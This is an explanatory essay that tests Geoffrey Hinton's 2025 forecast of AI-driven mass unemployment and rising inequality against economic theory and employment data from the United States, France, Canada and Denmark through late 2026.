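# Geoffrey Hinton's 2025 forecast that AI will make a few people richer and most people poorer

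## What Hinton predicted, and what would count as its coming true

In September 2025 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton told the Financial Times that artificial intelligence would put large numbers of people out of work, raise profits sharply and leave most people poorer. The fear that machines will take people's jobs is at least two centuries old, and economists call the result technological unemployment. Hinton's forecast drew attention partly because he had helped to invent the technology, and partly because he blamed capitalism rather than the technology for the outcome.

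Hinton, born in London in 1947, is a professor emeritus at the University of Toronto. He has spent most of his career on neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting the strength of the connections between many simple units. Today's chatbots run on such networks. The University of Toronto's *In his words* recounts that his work on neural networks won him the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, which he shared with John Hopfield of Princeton. He worked for Google for ten years, until 2023.

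Hinton is not an economist, though his uncle Colin Clark was one, and a pioneer of national income statistics. Hinton's first degree was in experimental psychology, and at the Sana AI Summit in New York in late May 2026 he jokingly described himself as a theoretical psychologist hiding in computer science (Fortune, 2026). He knows as well as anyone what AI systems may soon be able to do, but whether unemployment follows also depends on how employers, customers and governments respond, and he has no special expertise in that. His view has also changed a good deal. In 2018 he expected AI to take over routine tasks without replacing people. By 2023 he worried that it would upend the job market, and in 2024 he said that the British government would have to bring in a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone regardless of means or work.

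### The interview

*77-Year-Old ‘Godfather of AI’ Says His Girlfriend Dumped Him Via ChatGPT* (Shibu, 2025) dates the Financial Times interview to Friday 5 September 2025. *Geoffrey Hinton’s shocking revelations* (Red Hot Cyber, 2025) says it took place over lunch. The conversation also covered bioweapons, China, regulation and Hinton's love life. Hinton made the forecast in a few sentences, with no model or data behind them.

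Ma (2026) quotes Hinton's forecast in *‘Godfather of AI’ says the technology will create massive unemployment*, a reissue of a story that Fortune magazine first ran on 6 September 2025. Hinton said that "rich people are going to use AI to replace workers" and that "it's going to create massive unemployment and a huge rise in profits". He said this would "make a few people much richer and most people poorer", and added, "That's not AI's fault, that is the capitalist system."

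That last sentence expresses a political opinion (Hinton is a socialist), but it also makes the forecast conditional on present economic arrangements. If the economic system is at fault, the same machines under different ownership, taxes or labour law might make nearly everyone better off. Hinton did not say which arrangements he would change, though he doubted that a basic income would be enough.

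Hinton introduced his forecast as "what's actually going to happen", but in the same interview he also said that "people who tell you what is going to happen are just being silly". The two remarks don't quite contradict each other, because the second was about AI as a whole, which he thought might turn out amazingly good or amazingly bad, and he allowed that "we can make guesses". It is fair to read the forecast as one of those guesses, and its confident wording as weak evidence of how sure he was.

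### Four claims

The forecast contains four predictions:

- Firms use AI to replace workers.
- Unemployment becomes massive.
- Profits rise hugely.
- A few people become much richer and most people become poorer.

Hinton ran these predictions together as if each led to the next, but one can come true without another. A firm can replace a clerk who then finds another job within a month. Profits can rise sharply while nearly everyone has work. Even with unemployment at 15 per cent, 85 of every 100 people in the labour force still have jobs, so mass unemployment could not by itself make most people poorer. Pay would also have to fall, or fail to keep up with prices, for people who are still working.

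**Replacing workers.** Economists use "displacement" to mean the loss of work to machines. Layoffs are not a very good measure of it, because a firm can shrink a department by leaving vacancies open, and a firm that cuts jobs because of poor sales may blame AI. A better test uses AI exposure, a measure of how many of an occupation's tasks AI could do or is already doing. If employment in highly exposed occupations falls behind employment in the rest, displacement is a plausible cause, though a rise in interest rates or a slump in one industry can produce a similar pattern. When Hinton spoke, the evidence was thin. Ma reported that layoffs had not spiked but that openings for new graduates seemed to be shrinking. A survey by the New York Federal Reserve found that companies using AI were much more likely to retrain employees than to fire them.

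**Massive unemployment.** The unemployment rate is the share of the labour force, meaning people working or looking for work, who have no job. In the United States, a person without a job generally has to have looked for one in the past four weeks to count as unemployed. People who give up looking leave the labour force, so the rate can understate job losses. Suppose 4 people in a labour force of 100 are unemployed and AI costs another 10 their jobs. If all 10 look for new ones, the rate rises from 4 to 14 per cent. If all 10 give up, the labour force shrinks to 90 and the rate is only 4.4 per cent. The test should therefore also include the share of all adults who have a job, which falls in both cases. A laid-off translator who now delivers parcels counts as employed in both measures, so any damage will be in income.

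Unemployment of around 10 per cent that lasts a year or more seems about the least that "massive" can mean. In the United States, where the rate was a little over 4 per cent when Hinton made his forecast, that would be roughly ten million more people out of work than in September 2025. American unemployment reached 10 per cent in October 2009, after the financial crisis, and took six years to fall back to 5. It rose higher in April 2020, to 14.8 per cent, when the pandemic closed much of the economy, but it was below 7 by the end of that year because most of the closures were temporary. Jobs taken by AI would presumably not come back as restaurant jobs did in 2020, so the years after the financial crisis are the closer comparison. For the forecast to come true, AI would also have to be the cause of the unemployment. An ordinary recession could produce the same rate, and only the pattern across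 occupations would help to tell the two apart.

**A huge rise in profits.** Profit is what a firm has left from its sales after paying its costs, including wages. Total profits rise in most years because prices rise and the economy grows, so profits as a share of national income are a better measure. The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers as wages and benefits. It moves roughly opposite to the profit share, since most of the rest of national income goes to owners of capital. If firms were replacing workers with cheaper machines and keeping the savings, the profit share would rise and the labour share would fall. Whose profits rise also matters, because a boom at the few companies that sell AI chips and models would raise the national total without showing that any of their customers had saved on wages.

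**Richer and poorer.** The statistic for this claim is real income, which is income adjusted for changes in prices. Someone whose pay rises by 3 per cent while prices rise by 4 has lost about 1 per cent of real income. The median, the income of the household in the middle, is a much better measure than the average, which a few very large gains can pull up while most people lose ground. The median is still imperfect because the middle household in one year is not the same household as in another. The share of income and wealth going to the top 1 per cent or so would show whether a few people are becoming much richer. Wealth matters as much as income here, because gains from AI may reach the rich through rising share prices long before companies pay dividends.

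### What "poorer" means

Hinton's forecast means very different things depending on whether "poorer" is absolute or relative. In an economy that produces 100 units of income a year, workers might receive 60 and owners 40. If AI raises output to 120 and the owners keep the whole gain, each group receives 60. The labour share falls from 60 to 50 per cent and the owners' income grows by half, but the workers can still buy as much as before, so they are poorer only relative to the owners.

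If competition from machines also pushes down pay, so that workers receive 54 of the 120, they are poorer in both senses, because the labour share is 45 per cent and their real income has dropped by a tenth.

The forecast is modest if it means that most people will become poorer relative to the rich. By most measures, the share of American income going to top earners has been rising since about 1980 for reasons other than AI, and that trend would only have to continue. The forecast is bold if it means that most people's real incomes will fall while the economy grows. Median real income does sometimes fall, but usually during a recession or a burst of inflation, and it usually recovers. The forecast could also mean that people will be poorer than they would have been without AI, even if they are better off than today. No published statistic can show that directly, because it requires an estimate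 of how the economy would have done without AI.

Hinton did not say whether he meant poorer in absolute terms or relative to the rich. The plain meaning of "most people poorer" is absolute, and it should be tested first. It would come true if median real income fell for several years and inflation or recession did not explain the fall. If only the gap between rich and poor widened, just the weaker, relative version of the forecast would have come true.

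### What the forecast leaves open

Hinton gave no date, number, country or probability for his economic forecast. "Massive" unemployment could mean 10 per cent or 40, in the United States or everywhere, in 2027 or 2045. He has been more specific about the danger that AI will wipe out humanity, putting the chance at 10 to 20 per cent and, Shibu notes, attaching a period of 30 years to it in December 2024. He also did not mean that AI would affect every occupation equally. A few months before the economic forecast, he had said that health care would be safe because patients would always want more of it.

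Hinton's forecast has no deadline, so low unemployment in any particular year, whether 2026 or 2030, would not prove it wrong. The figures can show whether the economy has moved in the predicted direction since September 2025, and how far, but this is a weaker test than his confident phrasing seems to call for.

### What he has said since

Hinton has returned to the subject repeatedly. Fortune, which has covered him closely, republishes its articles, so his old remarks can look new.

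In October 2025 Bloomberg asked Hinton whether the vast sums going into AI could pay off without destroying jobs. "I believe that it can't," he replied (Fortune, 2025). He was firmer about the motive for replacing workers than in his September forecast, but he added no date or quantity.

The following month he appeared with the US senator Bernie Sanders at Georgetown University in Washington, where he said technology leaders were "betting on AI replacing a lot of workers". Fore quotes the line in *‘Godfather of AI’ predicts mass unemployment is on its way*, which Fortune republished in August 2026. A claim about what companies are betting on is easier to defend than a forecast, because it can be true even if AI doesn't replace those workers.

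Hinton came closest to naming a date at the end of December 2025, when he told CNN that in 2026 AI would become able to replace many more jobs. That is a prediction about what the technology can do, and it could come true without changing the unemployment rate, because AI may be able to do a job for years before employers reorganise the work around it.

His most recent comments, to the Guardian, are gloomier about AI but vaguer about jobs. TechRadar's *‘It might be that we would have been better off never developing it’*, published on 4 November 2026, reports his warning that AI could create "a huge gap between rich and poor", with a risk of "society being torn apart". This is the relative reading of the forecast, since such a gap can open up without most people losing any real income.

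A few quoted phrases aren't enough evidence to call this a retreat, and the "could" is TechRadar's word and may not be Hinton's. He has not withdrawn any of the four claims. Fourteen months later, he still has not said when he expects mass unemployment or how high he thinks unemployment will go.

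## Why Hinton expects mass unemployment, and how economists answer

Hinton gave the Financial Times very little argument for his conclusion, but he had explained his reasoning three months earlier, in June 2025, on the podcast *The Diary of a CEO* (transcript in The Singju Post, 2025). He thinks AI has more in common with the machines that replaced muscle in the Industrial Revolution than with cash machines, which he said put few bank tellers out of work because the tellers moved on to more interesting tasks. "You can't have a job digging ditches now", he said, because a machine digs so much better. He expects AI to replace people in "mundane intellectual labor", such as answering letters of complaint.

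Hinton's argument depends on four premises: AI will be able to do mundane intellectual labour, firms will use it because it is cheaper than people, demand for most kinds of work will not grow enough to keep everyone employed, and AI will also be able to do any new jobs. Mass unemployment follows only if all four are true for a large share of jobs at the same time, and if those jobs disappear faster than people can retrain or retire.

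### Can AI do the work?

The best AI systems of late 2026 often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they can easily draft a letter or summarise a file. The premise is now mostly true of tasks but less true of whole jobs, because most jobs mix routine mental work with other things, such as dealing with people and taking the blame for mistakes.

Programming is the best place to see how much the remaining human work matters, because AI tools are most advanced there. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier. With the full range of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unsupervised, developers made 180 per cent more commits (saved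 batches of changes to code), but they worked on only 50 per cent more projects and put out only 30 per cent more finished releases.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to bottlenecks. Someone still has to review the code and decide what to release, and more code is a poor substitute for a reviewer's time. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between the two at 0.25, where zero would mean neither could replace the other at all. While that holds, even unlimited code would raise output by only a limited amount. Their data omit most software that companies write for their own use, and other office work may have different bottlenecks.

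Hinton has a good answer to the point about whole jobs. AI can eliminate jobs without doing all of any one of them, and he expects one person with an AI assistant to do what ten people did before. He could add that bottlenecks don't last for ever. Autocomplete alone raised releases by 10 per cent, a third of the gain from the full range of tools, and reviewing code is also mental work that AI may take over.

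### Will firms use it to replace people?

Hinton says that the law obliges companies to maximise profits. This overstates the law, since American courts leave directors much discretion, but competition pushes firms the same way. In October 2025 he added that, apart from charging fees for chatbots, the obvious way for companies to make money from their AI investments is to replace workers with something cheaper. Ma (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech giants can’t profit from their astronomical investments*, reports that analysts expected Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet and Amazon to raise their combined capital spending from $360 billion to $420 billion in the next fiscal year.

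This is decent evidence of what the companies hope for, but weak evidence of what will happen. Investors can lose their money, as many who funded fibre-optic cable in the 1990s did. AI companies can also earn money from tools that help employees produce more.

Even if all the money had to come from replacing workers, mass unemployment would not necessarily follow. American employers spend roughly $15 trillion a year on wages and benefits. Suppose AI suppliers needed to earn $420 billion a year from replacing workers, and could charge customers a third of what those customers saved. Customers would have to save about $1.3 trillion a year, which is 8 to 9 per cent of American pay and a much smaller share of the world's. Saving that much would eliminate many jobs, but it would cause mass unemployment only if most of the people who lost them failed to find others.

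Hinton has some support among economists on the direction in which companies are taking AI. Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate, warned in March 2026 that AI was on a labour-displacing path, according to the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative's *AI Is Being Built to Replace You—Not Help You* (2026). But Acemoglu doubts the more drastic forecasts. The initiative's *Nobel Prize-winning economist isn’t convinced by Anthropic CEO’s warning* (2026) notes that a month later he was responding to Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, rather than to Hinton, and was unpersuaded by Amodei's forecast that AI would eliminate half of entry-level office jobs.

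### Will demand grow enough?

Hinton's best example is his niece, who answers letters of complaint to a health service. Each letter used to take her 25 minutes. Now she scans the complaint into a chatbot, checks the reply it drafts, and finishes in five minutes. She can do the work of five people, so Hinton concludes that the service needs a fifth as many people in her job.

That conclusion assumes that the number of letters stays the same. When something becomes cheaper, people usually buy more of it, and the price elasticity of demand measures how much more: it is the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one per cent. The economist James Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, gives a simple model that fits the niece's case. Suppose that labour is the only cost, that competition passes every saving on to customers, and that the elasticity,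 e, is constant. Once a clerk can write five times as many letters in a day, the price of a letter falls to a fifth, and customers want 5^e times as many. Since each clerk also writes five times as many, the number of clerks becomes 5^e divided by 5, or 5^(e−1), times its old level. Starting from 100 clerks who write 100 letters an hour between them, the results are:

| Elasticity (e) | Letters an hour | Clerks |
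|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20 |
| 0.3 | 162 | 32 |
| 1 | 500 | 100 |
| 1.5 | 1,118 | 224 |

The top row shows Hinton's conclusion. It is a reasonable guess for complaints, because a health service needs only one reply per complaint, however little each reply costs, though the number of complaints could rise if patients use chatbots to write them.

He exempts health care because he thinks it belongs further down the table. If doctors were five times as efficient, he said, "we could all have five times as much healthcare for the same price", which is what happens at an elasticity of 1. That elasticity may be too high. The RAND Corporation randomly assigned American families to different insurance plans in the 1970s and found an elasticity of only about 0.2. On that figure alone, making doctors five times as efficient would cut their number by more than 70 per cent. Hinton's exemption makes more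 sense where waiting lists ration care, because a faster doctor there sees more patients. Health care has also grown because populations have aged and incomes have risen, and the formula leaves out both.

It leaves out other things that matter more for clerks. Labour is rarely the only cost. If it makes up half the price of a letter, the price falls by 40 per cent instead of 80, and at an elasticity of 1.5 the number of clerks drops by 57 per cent instead of more than doubling. A firm with little competition may keep the saving rather than cut its price. And if AI does the whole job, more demand for letters creates no work for clerks.

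Elasticity also changes over time. Bessen estimates that it fell from 2.13 in 1810 to 0.02 in 1995 for cotton cloth in the United States, and from 6.77 in 1910 to 0.15 in 2007 for cars. When cloth was expensive, people had many uses for it that they could not afford. Output per worker rose nearly thirtyfold during the nineteenth century, but consumption rose a hundredfold, so the mills kept hiring. Once people had about as much cloth as they wanted, better machines mostly eliminated jobs. American mills weaving cotton and synthetic cloth had more than 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011, though imports account for some of that fall.

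Hinton's premise therefore depends on whether office work today is more like cloth in 1810 or cloth in 1995. He told his interviewer that most jobs are not like health care, but offered no data. He said paralegals won't be needed for much longer, but Bessen found that their numbers had grown as software for searching legal documents spread. The number of accountants also grew, quadrupling in the 40 years after the first electronic spreadsheet appeared in 1979, according to Klein's *Why the AI job apocalypse (probably) won't happen*.

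The most recent evidence, from software, fits Hinton's forecast better. Demirer and colleagues found that developers had been publishing more new apps since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of the four marketplaces they checked. Perhaps many of the extra apps are poor, or people need longer to find them. But if demand for software is inelastic, even a modest gain in output per programmer would reduce employment. At an elasticity of 0.3, if each programmer produced 30 per cent more, about 17 per cent of programming jobs would disappear.

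### Won't people spend the savings on something else?

The formula covers one occupation, and a fall in the number of clerks need not mean a fall in total employment. A health service that goes from 100 clerks to 20 saves 80 salaries. It can use the money to hire nurses, or the government can cut taxes and people can spend the money on restaurants and holidays. Economists use the term "lump-of-labour fallacy" for the mistaken belief that an economy contains a fixed amount of work, so that people lose whatever work a machine does. Fortune (2026) quotes an essay from the venture capital firm a16z that dismisses fears of AI as this fallacy "with updated branding". The firm invests in AI companies and so has an interest in dismissing those fears, but it is standard economics that the amount of work isn't fixed.

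Few economists seem to have answered Hinton by name, and those who have were mostly replying to remarks he made before September 2025. One of them, Atanu Dey, points out in *AI and Jobs*, a May 2025 post on the blog Deeshaa, that farming's share of American employment fell from 46 per cent in 1890 to less than 2 per cent in 2024 without lasting mass unemployment, because people moved into factories and then services. The record is impressive, but the move took well over a century, and many who left physical work ended up in the sort of mental work that AI can now do.

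Dean Baker wrote *Google AI Expert Warns of Massive Uptick in Productivity Growth* in response to a 2023 New York Times interview with Hinton. If AI replaced as many workers as Hinton feared, Baker argues, productivity would soar, there would be downward pressure on prices, and pensions would become easy to pay for. He blames any increase in inequality on rules such as patents and copyright, a view close to Hinton's remark about capitalism. His reply shows that a country could afford to support people who lost their jobs, but not that they would find new ones.

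Hinton's argument does not have to rely on the lump-of-labour fallacy. He can accept that people will always want more and still expect mass unemployment, so long as AI can supply the new things they want as cheaply as the old.

### Would the new jobs be safe from AI?

Once AI can handle all routine mental work, Hinton asked on the podcast, "what new jobs is it going to create?" *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) offers the standard framework for this question. It treats production as a list of tasks that firms divide between people and machines. Automation displaces people from some tasks, but it also lowers costs, so firms produce more and need more people for the tasks that machines can't do. New tasks in which people have the advantage also bring work back.

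In this model, the gains need not match the losses. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the slower growth of American employment over the three decades before 2019 partly to faster displacement and slower creation of new tasks. The new tasks help workers only because the model defines them as tasks that people do relatively well. Hinton claims that AI will leave few such tasks, so the model can't be used to refute him, because it assumes they exist.

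The theory of comparative advantage offers a more general defence. Suppose an AI server can draft either 10 contracts or 20 letters in an hour, and a person either 1 contract or 5 letters. The server is better at both, but it gives up half a contract for each letter it writes, while the person gives up only a fifth of one. If servers are scarce, more gets done when they draft contracts and people are employed to write letters.

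Comparative advantage guarantees people something useful to do, but not a living wage. The server could write the person's five letters in 15 minutes. If an hour of server time costs $80, no employer will pay the person more than $20 an hour, and if the cost falls to $8, the limit falls to $2. Where the minimum wage is above the limit, or people refuse to work for so little, the result is still joblessness. Much therefore depends on whether computing power stays scarce and expensive.

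Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago, gives a different kind of answer in *What will be scarce?*, which addresses the general fear of job losses but does not discuss Hinton. He assumes for the sake of argument that machines can make everything people now make. He argues that as people grow richer, they spend more on things whose value depends partly on who provides them. He calls this the relational sector and includes teaching, nursing, therapy and hospitality. In an experiment of his, being the only copy raised the value of a human-made art print by 44 per cent, but that of an AI-made print by only 21 per cent. He estimates that these sectors employ nearly 50 million people in the United States, a little under a third of all workers.

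Most of the other objections weaken as AI improves, but this one would still apply to the superintelligence that Hinton guesses is 10 to 20 years away, because a machine can't become human. It is much less certain how many jobs can depend on being done by a human. Art prints are very different from nursing, and the 50 million must include many people whose customers would be happy with a machine. Replying to Imas, the economist Philip Trammell observes that people are hundreds of times richer than in the Dark Ages but still spend almost nothing on human performers, because inventors keep coming up with other things to buy. Imas himself accepts that the labour share may fall, and thinks his argument works best for rich countries. The relational sector also needs customers with money, so it would lose business if the clerks who hire personal trainers were laid off.

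### The radiologists

Hinton has made one forecast about jobs that is old enough to check. At a conference in Toronto in 2016, he said people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans. The New Republic (2024) quotes him as saying it was "completely obvious" that deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, would do better than radiologists within five years, although "it might be 10 years". He compared radiologists to a cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff and not yet looked down. In 2023, he predicted that AI would take another 10 or 15 years to catch up with them.

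In 2025 Hinton told the New York Times that he had been speaking only about image analysis, and that radiologists would work with AI and become more efficient (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*). His clarification is only partly convincing, because although his remark about deep learning may well have been about reading images, his advice to stop training radiologists makes sense only as a forecast about jobs.

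That forecast was wrong. Christoph Herpfer, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the number of active radiologists in the United States grew by about 10 per cent over the decade. Their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9 per cent in a year. Pay is the better measure of demand, because training places limit the number of radiologists, and a fall in demand would probably affect their pay first. In May 2026 there were 7,469 open radiology posts, about a fifth of which had been vacant for more than 60 days.

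Economists have answered Hinton most directly on radiology. In Planet Money's *What America's top economists are saying about AI and inequality*, from January 2025, the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson agrees that the systems became very good. But he counts about 27 tasks in a radiologist's job, of which reading images is one. Herpfer makes the same point, adding that doctors who save time on scans spend it on their other tasks. Demand also grew, and radiologists' caseloads rose by 25 per cent between 2018 and early 2025, partly because AI tools had made scans cheaper and faster to produce.

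Hinton's defenders can reply that law and insurance protect radiologists' jobs. Medicare and Medicaid, the American public health insurers, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. A hospital that relied on software alone would lose income, and it is unclear who would be liable for a missed tumour. Radiologists could therefore keep their jobs even if AI read every scan better than they did, so the number of radiologists is a poor guide to what happens in jobs without these protections.

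This is a fair objection, and it limits how far we can generalise from radiology to complaints clerks, who need no licence and whose letters can legally be written by a machine. But the rules don't explain why demand for scans grew so fast, which Hinton also did not foresee. In 2016 he inferred what would happen to radiologists directly from what machines would be able to do. He corrected this mistake for doctors in 2025 by exempting health care, but he still assumes, without evidence, that demand will not grow in most other occupations.

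## What has happened to employment since September 2025

Unemployment in the United States is slightly lower than when Hinton made his forecast. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put the official rate at 4.4 per cent in September 2025, 4.3 per cent in March 2026 and 4.0 per cent in November 2026, the latest month published. October 2025 has no figure because a government shutdown stopped the Bureau from surveying households.

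Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026) reports 6.9 million unemployed people. The unemployment rate would have to be two and a half times as high to reach 10 per cent, which is roughly the lowest rate that could be called "massive" unemployment. Hinton told CNN that AI would become able to replace many more jobs in 2026. He may have been right about that, but unemployment did not rise.

Job growth has been weak, however. Employers added an average of 67,000 jobs a month in the year before November, according to J News Network's *U.S. Payrolls Fall 6,000 in November as Hiring Stalls, BLS Reports* (2026). In November they cut 6,000, though economists had expected them to add 90,000. The Bureau of Labor Statistics often revises these estimates (it lowered September's from 60,000 to 3,000), so one month's figure is weak evidence of a trend.

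November's job losses by industry don't suggest that AI caused them. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) lists 31,000 jobs lost in leisure and hospitality, 13,000 in transport and warehousing and 12,000 in government. Chatbots can do little of the work in hotels and warehouses. Manufacturers added 13,000 jobs, helped by investment in AI. *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (CBS News, 2026) links the slowdown to high interest rates and inflation.

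Unemployment fell in November, despite job losses, because people left the labour force, which shrank by 178,000 that month and by 1 million over the year. The share of adults with a job is therefore a useful check on the unemployment rate. The September figures below are the ones the Bureau first published.

| | September 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 4.4% | 4.0% |
| Share of adults in the labour force | 62.4% | 61.8% |
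| Share of adults with a job | 59.7% | 59.3% |
| Average private-sector working week | 34.2 hours | 34.4 hours |

The share of adults with a job has fallen by 0.4 percentage points, or roughly a million people. If the million who left the labour force had stayed in it and found no work, unemployment would be about 4.6 per cent. AI is unlikely to explain most of the fall, because the population is ageing and immigration has dropped. The economist Carl Weinberg, whom Rainey quotes, thinks the economy is close to full employment and employers are running out of people to hire. But a shortage of workers would normally push up pay, and hourly pay rose less than prices. Demand for workers is probably a little weaker than the unemployment rate suggests, but not nearly weak enough to make Hinton's forecast true.

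Canada began the period with higher unemployment, at 7.1 per cent in September 2025. The rate among 15- to 24-year-olds was 14.6 per cent, which Statistics Canada (2026) describes as the highest since 2010 outside the pandemic. It fell to 13.3 per cent by the end of the year but was back above 14 per cent in February 2026. Youth unemployment was similarly high in 2010, long before today's AI chatbots.

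### Young workers in exposed jobs

AI could be replacing people without yet affecting the totals. If so, the effect should appear first in the most exposed occupations. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the best-known evidence that this is happening. The researchers used records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, to follow a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. Together, the firms had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees. The researchers sorted occupations into five groups by AI exposure and compared employment in each group by age.

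Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11 per cent between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. In the other three groups it grew by about 10 per cent. For every 100 young people who had exposed jobs at the start, there are now 89, which is 19 per cent fewer than the 110 there would be if exposed jobs had grown as fast as the rest. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report this 19 per cent gap. About half of it comes from growth in other occupations, so it does not mean that a fifth of the exposed jobs have vanished.

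Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed group rose by 4 per cent, compared with 6 per cent for the whole sample. The researchers conclude that there has been no widespread displacement, and note that the Budget Lab at Yale, among others, reached a similar conclusion in 2025.

The gap has grown since Brynjolfsson and colleagues first reported it, but by less than the rise in their headline figures. They put it at 13 per cent using data to July 2025, and raised this to 16 per cent in November 2025. Both figures came from a regression that adjusted for shocks to individual firms. On the simpler measure they now prefer, the gap grew by four percentage points, from 15 per cent in July 2025 to 19 per cent in June 2026. Most of it had therefore opened before Hinton spoke to the Financial Times.

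Employers created the gap by hiring fewer young people. Young workers in exposed jobs have become less likely to leave or lose them since 2022. AI is a plausible cause for two reasons. The losses are concentrated in occupations where people use the chatbot Claude to do tasks for them, rather than in those where they mostly use it as an aid. The losses are also steepest in the states where people use Claude most.

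### Why the gap barely affects the total

Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10 per cent of the ADP sample, and 57 per cent of them had jobs in the two most exposed groups in November 2022. Out of every 1,000 workers, at most 100 were in this age group, and 57 of those had exposed jobs. By June 2026 that number had fallen from 57 to 51. It would have risen to 63 if employment had kept pace, so the shortfall is 12 jobs, or 1.2 per cent of the original 1,000. Over the same period, the sample as a whole gained 60 jobs for every original 1,000.

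Even if all 12 of these missing workers were unemployed, the unemployment rate would be only about 1.2 points higher, and many must have found other work or stayed in education. The calculation probably overstates the national effect, because exposed occupations are more common in the ADP sample than in the whole economy.

So far there is little sign that the gap has spread to older workers. Workers aged 26 to 30 in the most exposed jobs have fallen slightly behind, but the difference is much smaller and partly within the margin of error. If half of all jobs were exposed and employment in them fell 19 per cent short at every age, the shortfall would be nearly 10 per cent of all jobs. That would be enough to cause massive unemployment if the people affected found no other work.

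### France and Canada

France shows a similar pattern. *Generative AI*, a study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues that the Banque de France published in October 2026, examined permanent contracts among 21- to 29-year-olds from January 2019 to March 2026. According to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*, the study found that permanent hires fell by 28 per cent between November 2022 and March 2026 in the most exposed occupations, such as translation and journalism, and by 7.5 per cent in the least exposed. The drop in the most exposed occupations amounts to about 75,000 fewer hires a year.

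However, the number of permanent contracts that ended also fell, by 23 per cent in the most exposed occupations and 6 per cent in the least. Firms that hire only to replace people who leave will hire less when fewer people leave, so most of the fall in hiring need not mean that there are fewer jobs. The fall in hiring could also have caused the fall in departures, if young people stayed in their jobs because they saw few openings elsewhere. Either way, Bergeaud and colleagues found that total employment did not differ significantly between firms that use AI intensively and other firms.

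Programming fits Hinton's forecast better. The French statistics office, Insee (2026), noted in March that employment in computer programming had declined over two years in both France and the United States, mostly among young entrants, while the industry's output kept rising. A slump in demand would normally reduce both employment and output. AI could be letting fewer people produce more, but companies could also be cutting back after hiring too many people earlier.

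Genre and Parpais surveyed about 7,000 French firms in early 2026 and found that two-thirds of those with at least 20 employees used generative AI. The firms expected it to reduce employment moderately over the next three years.

The Canadian evidence is less favourable to Hinton. In a January 2026 Statistics Canada study, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, Mehdi and Frenette compared jobs that AI might replace with jobs where it was more likely to help or had little to offer. Employment generally grew in both groups between November 2022 and December 2025. MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* covers a second Statistics Canada study, from November 2026. That study found that youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests a broader cause.

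All these studies rely on exposure, which measures what AI could do in an occupation or how people in general use it, not whether a particular worker's employer has adopted it. The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard avoided this weakness by asking 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations about their use of chatbots and matching the answers to official records of pay and hours. They found essentially no effect on either. But their surveys date from 2023 and 2024, when the tools were far weaker, so the result is a poor guide to 2026.

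### Other possible causes

Fortune (2026) reports that critics, including economists at Google, challenged the Stanford findings as soon as they appeared. Interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out, and technology companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic were starting to cut back. Either could have hurt young office workers even if AI had no effect.

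Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several of these explanations by comparing otherwise similar occupations. The table shows how much lower employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds was in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth.

| Adjusted for | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 |
| Remote work | 15.2 |
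| Share of workers with degrees | 9.1 |
| All three | 8.0 |

Adjusting for interest rates makes almost no difference to the gap, partly because the occupations most sensitive to rates, such as construction, tend to have little exposure to AI. The test is imperfect because its measure of sensitivity dates from before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that produce goods. But the gap kept widening after rates had stopped rising and begun to fall, which is hard to explain if rates were the main cause.

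**Over-hiring.** The gap hardly changes when the researchers leave out computer occupations, and it shrinks only slightly when they leave out technology firms. They also found that employment of young people in the most exposed jobs rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020. It has since fallen by about 30 points, which reversed the pandemic boom and left it about 17 points below its 2018–2019 level.

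**Education** is the most serious difficulty. Adjusting for the share of workers with degrees cuts the gap in half, and once the researchers adjust for all three factors, they can no longer rule out a gap of zero. Young graduates may be struggling for reasons unrelated to AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. But AI may also hurt graduates because it is good at what they learn at university, in which case the adjustment removes part of the real effect. The gap also appears in occupations with few graduates, which is some evidence that education isn't the whole explanation.

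**Trade policy.** None of the adjustments covers tariffs, but tariffs are an unlikely cause of the American gap. The United States raised them sharply only in 2025, after most of the gap had opened, and they mainly affect factories and farms, where AI exposure is low. Tariffs matter more in Canada, where Indeed Hiring Lab found that the trade war caused a sharp drop in car-parts manufacturing jobs in 2025. Mehdi and Frenette say they cannot separate the effects of AI from those of trade tensions, rapid population changes and the adjustment after the pandemic.

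The French study deals with other possible causes mainly through its comparisons. A general slowdown cannot easily explain why hiring fell so much further in occupations exposed to AI, unless exposed industries are more sensitive to the business cycle. Örebro University's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people* (2026) reports that researchers in Sweden attributed most of the fall in job advertisements there to a weaker economy, but still found that young people were losing ground to older people in fields related to AI.

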